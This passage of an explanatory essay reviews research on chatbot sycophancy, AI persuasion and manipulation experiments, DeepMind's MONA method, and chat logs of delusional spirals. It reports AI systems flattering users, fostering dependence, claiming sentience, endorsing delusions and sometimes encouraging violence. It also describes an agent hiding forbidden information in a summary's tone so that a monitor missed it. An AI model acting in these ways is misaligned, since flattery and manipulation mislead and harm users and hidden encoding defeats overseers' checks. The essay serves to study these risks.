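OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release, to treat problems of personality and behaviour as reasons to block a launch, and to let some users try new models early. Its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training. This could discourage flattery that people regret a week later. But it also creates an incentive to favour answers that make users easier to satisfy in future, the same incentive that Krueger and his co-authors wanted to keep hidden. A person who has come to depend on a chatbot may report being satisfied for years.

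### Whether users prefer flattery

The reward gap in Shapira's formula exists only if people rate agreement highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, after measuring how often 11 models sided with users. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title (Cheng and colleagues), the models included GPT-5 (released after OpenAI's rollback), a version of GPT-4o from before the faulty update, and models from six other developers. Sycophancy was therefore common beyond OpenAI and did not begin with the new reward signal, though we can't tell from an average over 11 models whether GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

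In the main experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to approve or disapprove of their conduct. Those who talked to the approving chatbot judged themselves about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many people in both groups described their chatbot as objective or fair. In a separate experiment with written replies, people trusted a reply less when the researchers attributed it to an AI, but the reply influenced their judgment just as much.

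Some of this preference may be a dislike of criticism, because the comparison chatbot disapproved of people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) also tested a neutral chatbot. They had 500 people talk briefly with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one praised its objectivity. Anthropic found a similar preference outside the laboratory, where users gave higher ratings to conversations with disempowerment potential, its measure of how far a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

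Ibrahim and her co-authors also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, but users felt increasingly understood, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than that of neutral chatbot users. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people.

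These effects are small, and the sycophantic chatbot did not make people more certain of their views than the neutral one did. But they are the best evidence for a part of the loop that the GPT-4o episode could not show: users change and then respond differently to the same kind of answer. The chatbots had no memory, so the change persisted in the users. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen (2026)*, whose full title adds that it "shifts preferences even when it is not", used a similar design. Participants talked to ChatGPT about assigned topics for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations among people assigned personal topics, compared with about 10% among those free to discuss anything, so assignment exposed people to much more of it than they would have sought.

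None of these studies trained a new model on ratings from the changed users, so the complete loop is still inferred from its parts. Flattery moves each user further towards what that user already thinks, so its effects on opinion could largely cancel out across a population, but it would still draw all of them towards the chatbot for advice.

### How MONA keeps optimisation short

If long-range optimisation gives a system reasons to influence its own future, developers could train it on immediate results only. Google DeepMind's MONA tries to do this without making the system useless at long tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards,

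r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA removes every later term and adds an overseer's forecast. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a summary.
2. The environment gives any immediate reward, *rᴵ*.
3. An overseer judges how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what it leads to, and gives an approval reward, *rᴬ*.
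4. Training adjusts the agent to raise *rᴵ + rᴬ* for that step alone, and the process repeats at the next step.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated loan applications. The agent first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

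Under ordinary training, the agent learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's loan as small relative to her income but warned of an extremely low margin for an English applicant with identical finances. The monitor detected no problem. Under MONA, the agent did not learn to do this because slanting the summary brought no immediate reward.

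The researchers then calculated approval by giving the summary to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the resulting loan decision, rather than by asking whether the summary looked good. The slanted summaries returned, even though training still optimised one step at a time. Approval now depended on what a reader did with the text, so the agent learned to influence the reader. The reader in that experiment was another model, but a person who acts on a chatbot's summary is in the same position.

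An agent trained with MONA learns only strategies whose value its overseer can foresee, so it misses good ones that the overseer would not understand. Farquhar et al. therefore do not recommend MONA for current systems, whose mistakes people can still mostly detect and fix.

### Who gives the approval

The same paper proves that MONA removes the agent's incentive to control later states or rewards, but not its incentive to control the approval for the current step. It also states that MONA cannot solve sycophancy, because a flattering answer needs only one step. A developer can make the steps smaller until the overseer can judge each one accurately, but in a conversation the natural step is a whole answer.

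Training on thumbs-up ratings is already close to myopic, since each rating concerns one exchange. Shortening the optimisation further would not have prevented the GPT-4o update. That training lacked the other half of MONA, an overseer who can foresee what an answer will lead to. Users often cannot foresee this well, because they ask about things they do not know. In the loop, earlier answers have also changed the users who rate later ones. The problem then lies in the judgment of the person who approves, rather than in the system's planning.

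Waiting for results does not avoid this difficulty. If users rated medical or financial advice a month after following it, they would catch some answers that sounded good but turned out badly. Farquhar and his co-authors also discuss a proposal to reduce sycophancy by showing raters simulated outcomes. But the more approval depends on outcomes, the more the training resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, with its incentive to shape what people do next. The researchers therefore rank approval based on actual outcomes as the least safe option. The safest is for an overseer to approve a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. The researchers expect that the best choice will often be slightly more permissive, with the overseer judging how useful the step is if the agent carries on.

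Another option is to have paid raters judge the model's answers instead of users. Williams et al. point out that a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it, so it cannot exploit that person's weaknesses as it can those of a user who reveals them in conversation. It can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share, such as a liking for confident answers. Paid raters would make it harder for training to single out a vulnerable 2%, but whatever misled the raters as a group would shape the answers everyone receives.

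## Getting people to act in a single conversation

Ratings can train a chatbot to please people, and people who feel understood come back for more advice. This matters for loss of control only if they also act on what the chatbot tells them. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen of the UK government's AI Security Institute says an AI system influences someone when it convinces them to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not. She describes such influence as a critical juncture in several routes to harm, including loss of control. Most experiments on AI persuasion have measured only beliefs, by asking people what they think before and after a chat, but a few recent ones also measured what people did.

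### Petitions and donations

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, recruited 14,779 UK adults for two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026. They assigned each person one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of mother pigs. Most participants then chatted with an AI model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The rest, a control group, chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. To sign afterwards, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

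The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The researchers reviewed other experiments on petition signing and found that these effects were as large as, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, although the earlier studies varied widely. In the first experiment, people also gave about 8p more of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition. The effect was much smaller on a more tedious task, in which people could click a button up to 100 times to raise money for the cause. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI clicked an average of only 2.3 more times, and this difference was not statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

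Results were broadly similar for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 can complete far longer tasks alone. Gausen reports that her team used extra training to make small, openly available models as persuasive as the best ones. A system that can complete only short tasks may therefore persuade people about as well as one that can work for hours.

### Persuading and mobilising

A chatbot can get people to sign a petition by persuading them, which means changing what they think, or by mobilising them to act on what they already think. Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear link between how much a version of the chatbot changed support for the petition and how much it affected signing. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. If the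 conversations had worked mainly by persuasion, the versions that changed opinions most should also have collected the most signatures.

These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individual people, so the people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. The correlations are also imprecise. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.05 from 15 data points is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the range is even wider with eight points.

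A comparison of strategies gives stronger evidence. Telling the model to supply facts and expert findings about the issue changed opinions more than most other strategies did, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points over the control group. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. Letting the model mix all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7. Versions of the chatbot that people said taught them more also changed more opinions, but they did not collect more signatures.

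Opinions also moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who had. A lack of room for supporters to move on the opinion scale did not explain this difference. A supporter may need only a prompt and a link to sign, whereas an opponent can come to like a petition more and still be far from signing it.

A chatbot can therefore get people to act without changing their aims, which is easier than winning over opponents. An agreeable chatbot is well placed to do this because it already tells users they are right. But relying on people's existing aims limits how far a single conversation can redirect them. Seven minutes of text mostly got people to do something they already approved of, while loss of control would require many people to act in ways they would reject if they understood the result.

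### A contest with expert persuaders

The same five researchers and three others then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations without being told whether their partner was human or an AI. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about 14 minutes. The table shows how far each type of human persuader moved opinion compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI models moved it.

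| Human persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Online workers with no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
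| Coached elite debaters | 43 | The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy positions for all the human persuaders, spent about eight paid hours each on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still led them by 4.6 points. It also persuaded 48% of the people who initially opposed its position, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

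During coaching, debaters practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their results improved by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, with each group compared with the AI in its own experiment (the 4.6 in the table combines all three). No individual persuader's estimated effect matched the AI's average.

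### Where the AI's lead came from

The AI's lead disappeared in a condition where the researchers held it to the debaters' typical speed and message length. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, whereas the AI had written 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. The AI's lead therefore seems to come from the rate at which it delivers text.

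Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput helps because it lets the AI make more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information.

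The researchers randomly assigned speed and length but not the number of claims, so the explanation based on claims is less certain than the effect of throughput. Slowing the AI also made people enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood, although their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as far. Even if the number of claims matters, it is unclear why. Each claim may persuade people a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that persuades a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

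Barak and Edelman doubted that superior intelligence would help an AI much with social manipulation. The contest does not refute them, because the AI appears to have won by making more claims rather than by understanding people better. But an AI can easily produce many claims, and this weakens a check that their argument relies on, which is that clients judge the advice they are given. Few people could verify 37 claims in 15 minutes.

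The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who did gave larger amounts.

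Throughput may not explain this result. The researchers did not slow the AI down in the donation experiment, and in their second petition experiment, supplying facts about the issue raised signing less than any other strategy did. However, the AI was instructed to explain what individual gifts achieve, which is a different kind of information. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms that the researchers thought might prompt giving, such as planning, emotion and anticipated regret, but the researchers warn that these uniformly higher ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. The conversations took place only in text, with copying and pasting disabled, and canvassers might do better face to face.

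### Manipulation attempts and their results

The AI in these contests mostly argued openly for a position. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), working mainly at Google DeepMind, asked whether manipulation is more effective than open argument at getting people to act. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. They distinguish it from rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence that the person can examine.

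One study tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investments and health supplements. About a third of the participants read cards with one-sided information. Another third talked to the model when it had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions not to deceive. The rest talked to the model when it had the same kind of goal but instructions to use manipulative techniques.

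A second AI model searched the policy conversations for eight such techniques, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of responses from the model given only a goal. These rates are approximate, because the second model was correct on about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of difficult ones.

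The extra manipulation made participants little more likely to act. After each conversation, they could take two actions, some of which cost them part of their bonus. The percentages below are from the study's raw counts.

| Action | Cards | Model with a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donate to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Ask to see a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
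| Invest a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Ask to see a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Pay for a trial of a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Only petition signing and investing rose significantly compared with the cards, and the model told to manipulate did not do significantly better than the model with a goal on any of the six actions. The effects look smaller than in the British petition experiments partly because the British control group had a neutral chat, while the cards also argued for one side. The table therefore shows what a conversation adds to reading one-sided text.

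Beliefs changed more than actions did, especially about money. Among people who initially preferred the other investment fund, 65% switched after talking to the model told to manipulate and 62% after talking to the model with only a goal, compared with 35% after reading the cards. In the health conversations, the model with only a goal did no better than the cards. Participants found it repetitive and unhelpful, and the researchers suspect that its safety restrictions on medical topics made it dull. Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK or US to act on policy and health, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. This is further evidence that changes in belief and action don't always go together.

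Some techniques may backfire. In the policy conversations, participants changed their beliefs less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. This does not show that the techniques caused the difference, since a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers need to measure how often a model manipulates people separately from how well the manipulation works, which matters for companies that set thresholds for manipulation. The results also show that a model with a goal can get people to act even when it is not instructed to manipulate them, so a system would not need to be skilled at deception to have this kind of influence.

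### From a signature to loss of control

The researchers paid all these participants for their time, whereas anyone hoping to persuade the public has to find an audience first. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes the cost of finding an audience in simulations of political campaigns. It estimates that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. It concludes that chatbots are probably not yet a substantial threat to democracies, because it is hard to get large numbers of people to talk to them. Ben Tappin's *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* likewise argues that the effect of digital content depends on how many people see it as well as on how persuasive it is. Tappin also worked on both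 sets of British experiments, and he and his co-authors acknowledge that such long conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid study.

This is a serious obstacle for a campaign, but much less of one for a chatbot whose users already give it their attention. However, the experiments combined a willing audience with an instruction to persuade, and chatbots in ordinary use are not normally instructed to push users towards a particular action. If a campaign or company adds that instruction, a human has chosen the aim, and any harm is closer to misuse than to loss of control.

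A model can still influence people without such an instruction. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with an AI about feminism. One version of the AI argued for it, another argued against it, and a third had no assigned position. The third also moved opinions in favour of feminism. This result covers one topic and a change of opinion rather than action, but it shows that a model can influence people in a direction that its instructions didn't specify.

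The experiments also tested only small actions. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the most anyone could give in the contest with canvassers was £1. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the petition results may not carry over to more serious decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated, and the weak result for repeated clicking suggests that influence may shrink as the effort required grows. Controlled experiments are unlikely to settle this, because researchers cannot ethically persuade people to make ruinous decisions. Building up commitments step by step worked for getting signatures within a single conversation, but none of these studies tested whether several weeks of it could lead someone to make a serious sacrifice.

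Participants also heard only one side. Outside the laboratory, people also hear from relatives, opponents and other chatbots, and they may trust a friend or doctor more than the strangers who proved less persuasive than the AI. If every side had equally persuasive AI, much of the effect might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that influence could then pass to the companies that build the models, because they can choose what their models argue for. That would concentrate power in human hands, which is a different problem from people losing control of the systems.

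A short warning can also help people resist persuasion by an AI. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some of their 3,208 American participants a warning before a political conversation with an AI. The warning said that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. It reduced the change in attitudes by about 48%, without significantly reducing people's trust in AI generally. Telling people which way the model would argue added no detectable protection. Knowing that a chatbot may be trying to persuade seems to matter more than knowing that it is a chatbot, since earlier research found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. About half the persuasive effect remained, even though participants had only just read the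 warning, and the preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

Most of the influence also fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their contests, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, their earlier conversation with the AI had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

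Fading conviction matters less for a single act than for a long project. Someone who transfers money or publishes a document while briefly convinced may be unable to undo it later. A project that lasts months requires people to keep acting, so a chatbot would have to renew its influence as their conviction faded. It has the chance to do so with users who return every day, but Hackenburg and his co-authors regard it as an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

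Gausen is more confident that influence accumulates with repeated exposure. In her team's month-long trial with 3,500 people, participants sought more companionship from AI even as they enjoyed it less. However, the trial measured attachment and wellbeing rather than whether participants followed the AI's advice.

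## How a chatbot and a user build up a false belief

Repeated conversations with a chatbot can gradually build up a false belief in a user, even if the chatbot has no aim and hasn't been told to persuade. A delusional spiral is a series of exchanges in which the user and chatbot reinforce each other until the user is confident of something false.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether a pattern he has noticed in the prime numbers is new, and the chatbot calls it promising. The next day he is a little more confident, so he asks how to publish "my discovery", and the chatbot responds to this bolder question with more enthusiasm. The chatbot has no record of the first exchange, but the man carries its effect into the second through the way he words his question. Over a series of such exchanges, his beliefs can move far from where they started, even though each response deals with only one message.

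### A model of the spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. A user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the model they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
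2. The bot draws a few facts that bear on the question, much like the day's headlines. It does not know the answer itself.
3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial response picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic response reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if the bot has to make it up.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The next round starts from the revised belief.

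The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that any given response is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier measurements of 50% to 70% for leading models as a rough guide to real chatbots. They call a spiral catastrophic if the user becomes at least 99% confident of the falsehood within a set number of rounds. This threshold represents the point at which someone might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

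The bot needs only the user's latest message as input. It has no bias toward either answer, does not plan ahead and stores nothing from earlier rounds, so any drift over many rounds comes from changes in the user's belief.

### Twelve confirmations

In the simulations, the user starts at 50% and talks to the bot for 100 rounds, and the bot draws two facts each time. A fact points towards safety with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous. The user in the basic version is naive, meaning that she takes the bot to be impartial. A message that points towards danger is therefore 1.5 times as likely, in her view, if vaccines really are dangerous, and it multiplies her odds by 1.5. A message that points towards safety divides them by 1.5. If *n* is the number of messages pointing towards danger minus the number pointing towards safety, then

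odds that vaccines are dangerous = 1.5ⁿ.

None of these messages needs to be convincing on its own for her to reach the threshold. One raises her confidence from 50% to 60%, three raise it to 77%, and six raise it to 92%. Eleven leave it just short of the threshold, at 98.9%, and twelve raise it to 99.2%.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate (π). An impartial bot rarely caused a catastrophic spiral, because 60% of the facts it reported pointed towards the truth. Even at a rate of 10%, the naive user spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial bot. With a fully sycophantic bot (π = 1), catastrophic spirals occurred in half of the conversations. What this bot reports doesn't depend on whether vaccines are safe, so the user is as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth.

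A simulated bot that makes random claims regardless of the user's opinion also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic bot at every sycophancy rate above zero. Random errors sometimes push the user back towards the truth, while a sycophantic bot's errors support whatever she already believes.

The figure of one half depends on settings that the researchers chose to be plausible but otherwise arbitrary, so it is not a forecast for real users. For example, a user who starts out more confident of the truth spirals less often. The researchers report that the comparisons between bots still hold when the settings change.

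### Why true facts and warnings do not end it

Chandra and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, stopping the bot from making things up. Their bot reported only true facts but still chose the most agreeable one. Catastrophic spirals became less common among naive users but still occurred.

Each fact has a 40% chance of pointing towards danger, so an impartial bot reports such a fact 40% of the time. A sycophantic bot that chooses between two facts can report one that points towards danger unless both point towards safety, which happens 36% of the time. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the bot can therefore support her truthfully 64% of the time. The table gives the chance that the next message supports the falsehood, using the model's settings and assuming that both sycophantic bots are fully sycophantic.

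| User's confidence in the falsehood | Impartial bot | Sycophantic bot, true facts only | Sycophantic bot that makes things up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 77% | 40% | 53% | 77% |
| 92% | 40% | 60% | 92% |
| 99% | 40% | 64% | 99% |

At the start, the truthful sycophant is no more misleading than the impartial bot. But if chance raises the user's confidence in the falsehood above about 71%, the next message is more likely to support the falsehood than to correct it. These probabilities imply that, in a conversation of unlimited length, about 15% of naive users would at some point reach 99% confidence in the falsehood, compared with under 1% of those who talked to an impartial bot.

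The other remedy is to warn the user. The warned user in the model knows how the bot chooses its responses but not how often it is sycophantic, so she estimates the sycophancy rate and the safety of vaccines together. In a simplified case, she is sure the rate is one half, and the bot can make things up. When she says vaccines are dangerous, it will agree 80% of the time if they are and 70% of the time if they aren't. Each agreement multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by only 8/7, so she would need 35 in a row to reach 99% confidence. A message that contradicts her changes her odds as much as it would if the bot were never sycophantic, because a sycophantic response would not have contradicted her.

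The warned user spiralled far less often than the naive one. Her rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial bot when sycophancy was between 10% and 50%, but it fell once sycophancy reached 60%, because the constant agreement showed her that the bot was sycophantic. Warning the user and limiting the bot to true statements did not eliminate the effect even when combined. The truthful sycophantic bot misled warned users more often than the one that made things up. The researchers think this is probably because selective reporting is harder to detect.

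Chandra and colleagues compare this with a result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the strategy. But the remaining effect is small in absolute terms. To move from even odds to 99%, the warned user must see a series of messages that would be 99 times as likely if the false claim were true. Because it is false, such a series can appear in at most one in 99 conversations, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. This limit does not apply to the naive user, who wrongly assumes that the bot is impartial. The paper's title refers to ideal Bayesians, and she does reason perfectly, but the large effects depend on that assumption.

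It is less clear whether a warning works as well on real people. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed that a chatbot was flattering them became sceptical, while others accepted or even welcomed the flattery. Even a rare effect could involve many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the user gets all her information from the bot and cannot leave before the hundredth round. Talking to friends, reading a newspaper or leaving early could each stop a spiral, so the danger is probably lower for someone with an ordinary social life than it is in the model.

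Outside information does not always correct the false belief, though. A user might hear one random true fact from another source for every message from a fully sycophantic bot that makes things up. If she is 55% confident in the falsehood, the outside facts outweigh the bot's messages and she tends to recover. If she is 90% confident, the bot supports the falsehood nine times in ten, while the outside facts point to the truth only six times in ten, so her confidence still tends to rise. Other sources therefore protect her best early on, unless she trusts them more than the bot, as she might trust a doctor.

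The model also covers only how beliefs form. Chandra and colleagues note that people in real spirals often spend excessive time with the chatbot and withdraw from others. Withdrawal would remove the sources of correction that the model leaves out, so a real user would become more like the simulated one as the spiral continues.

### Chat logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages in 4,761 real conversations from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from their chatbot use. Some answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by AI. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o.

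The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as claiming that the chatbot is conscious. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, with the three preceding messages as context. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for the rest, including those about harm. The researchers checked 560 of these judgments by hand, and the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

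Reliability varied widely by code. For each code, the table gives the average share of each participant's messages that matched and how many of the sampled matches the human raters confirmed.

| What the message does | Share of messages | Matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot calls the user or their ideas historic or cosmic | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
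| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User treats the chatbot as sentient | 20.6% | 7 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

More than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic in some way according to the paper's chart, and more than 80% according to its introduction. The figure for claims of historic or cosmic importance is probably much too high, because the raters rejected most of the matches they checked. The figure for claims of sentience is better supported.

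The chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as the users did. This may be because chatbots write longer messages, which leave more room for such statements, and it does not show that the chatbots started the delusions. In some logs, the chatbot did supply the error. A chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics led one user to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and the user decided to notify space agencies. Another user had been discussing AI sentience with a chatbot and brought it counterevidence from articles and acquaintances' accounts. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something suppressed. This user had other sources but interpreted them with the chatbot's help.

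The same themes also recurred among people with no evident connection. Nine of the 19 logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, nine involved discussions of AI sentience, and every participant at some point treated the chatbot as sentient. In Chandra's model, the direction in which a sycophantic bot leads users depends on what they say. Judging by the logs, real chatbots may also favour certain subjects, above all themselves, although users could have got the same ideas from popular culture.

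### Longer conversations and violent thoughts

Moore and colleagues also measured how long conversations continued after certain kinds of messages. After either party expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. After the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

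These correlations do not show what causes what. The chatbot's declarations of love might keep people talking, or people who are already attached might both talk longer and invite such declarations. If the declarations do prolong conversations, they also create more opportunities for the false belief to grow.

The researchers checked by hand every message flagged for violent or suicidal thoughts. They confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others, and only two of the 19 participants sent five or more of them. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases. It encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% according to the paper's text, but in 33.3% according to its chart and Moore and colleagues' online summary. Even the lower figure may be too high, because human raters confirmed only 3 of the 10 sampled messages labelled as encouraging or facilitating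 violence. The chatbots did sometimes encourage violence, but the labels are too unreliable to establish how often. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases.

The study also cannot show how common spirals are. The participants volunteered because they felt harmed, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. They had no comparison group of heavy chatbot users who weren't harmed, so much of the sycophancy they found might also appear in ordinary conversations. The accounts seem sound, since many of the same people later gave interviews that matched their logs. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who say they went through such episodes.

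### Where the belief is stored

The logs alone don't rule out that the chatbots only echoed delusions that would have grown anyway. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tests this possibility with a statistical model of the same 19 users' chats. In the model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages will do so, and this influence fades with each turn. The researchers estimated four such influences: user on chatbot, chatbot on user, and each party on its own later messages.

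A version of the model without any influence from chatbot to user fitted the logs much worse than the full model. In the full model, a user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, about four and a half times as strong as the chatbot's effect on the user, but it faded by half in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user lasted nearly twice as long. The largest influence overall was the chatbot's effect on itself, which on average roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion.

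A language model reads its own earlier replies as part of the text it is continuing, so agreement in one reply makes agreement in the next more likely. The bot in Chandra's model does not do this. In real conversations, the drift toward a false belief persists in both the user's mind and the transcript. Starting a new chat removes the transcript, unless something carries it over, but the user still holds the belief.

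This is the best quantitative evidence so far that the chatbot and the user influence each other, but it does not prove causation. The method tests whether the chatbot's messages help predict the user's next ones beyond what the user's own history predicts. Something outside the chat, such as a sleepless night, could affect both. An experiment would show whether the influence is causal, but the researchers rule it out because it would mean trying to induce delusions in people.

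### Whether newer models still do it

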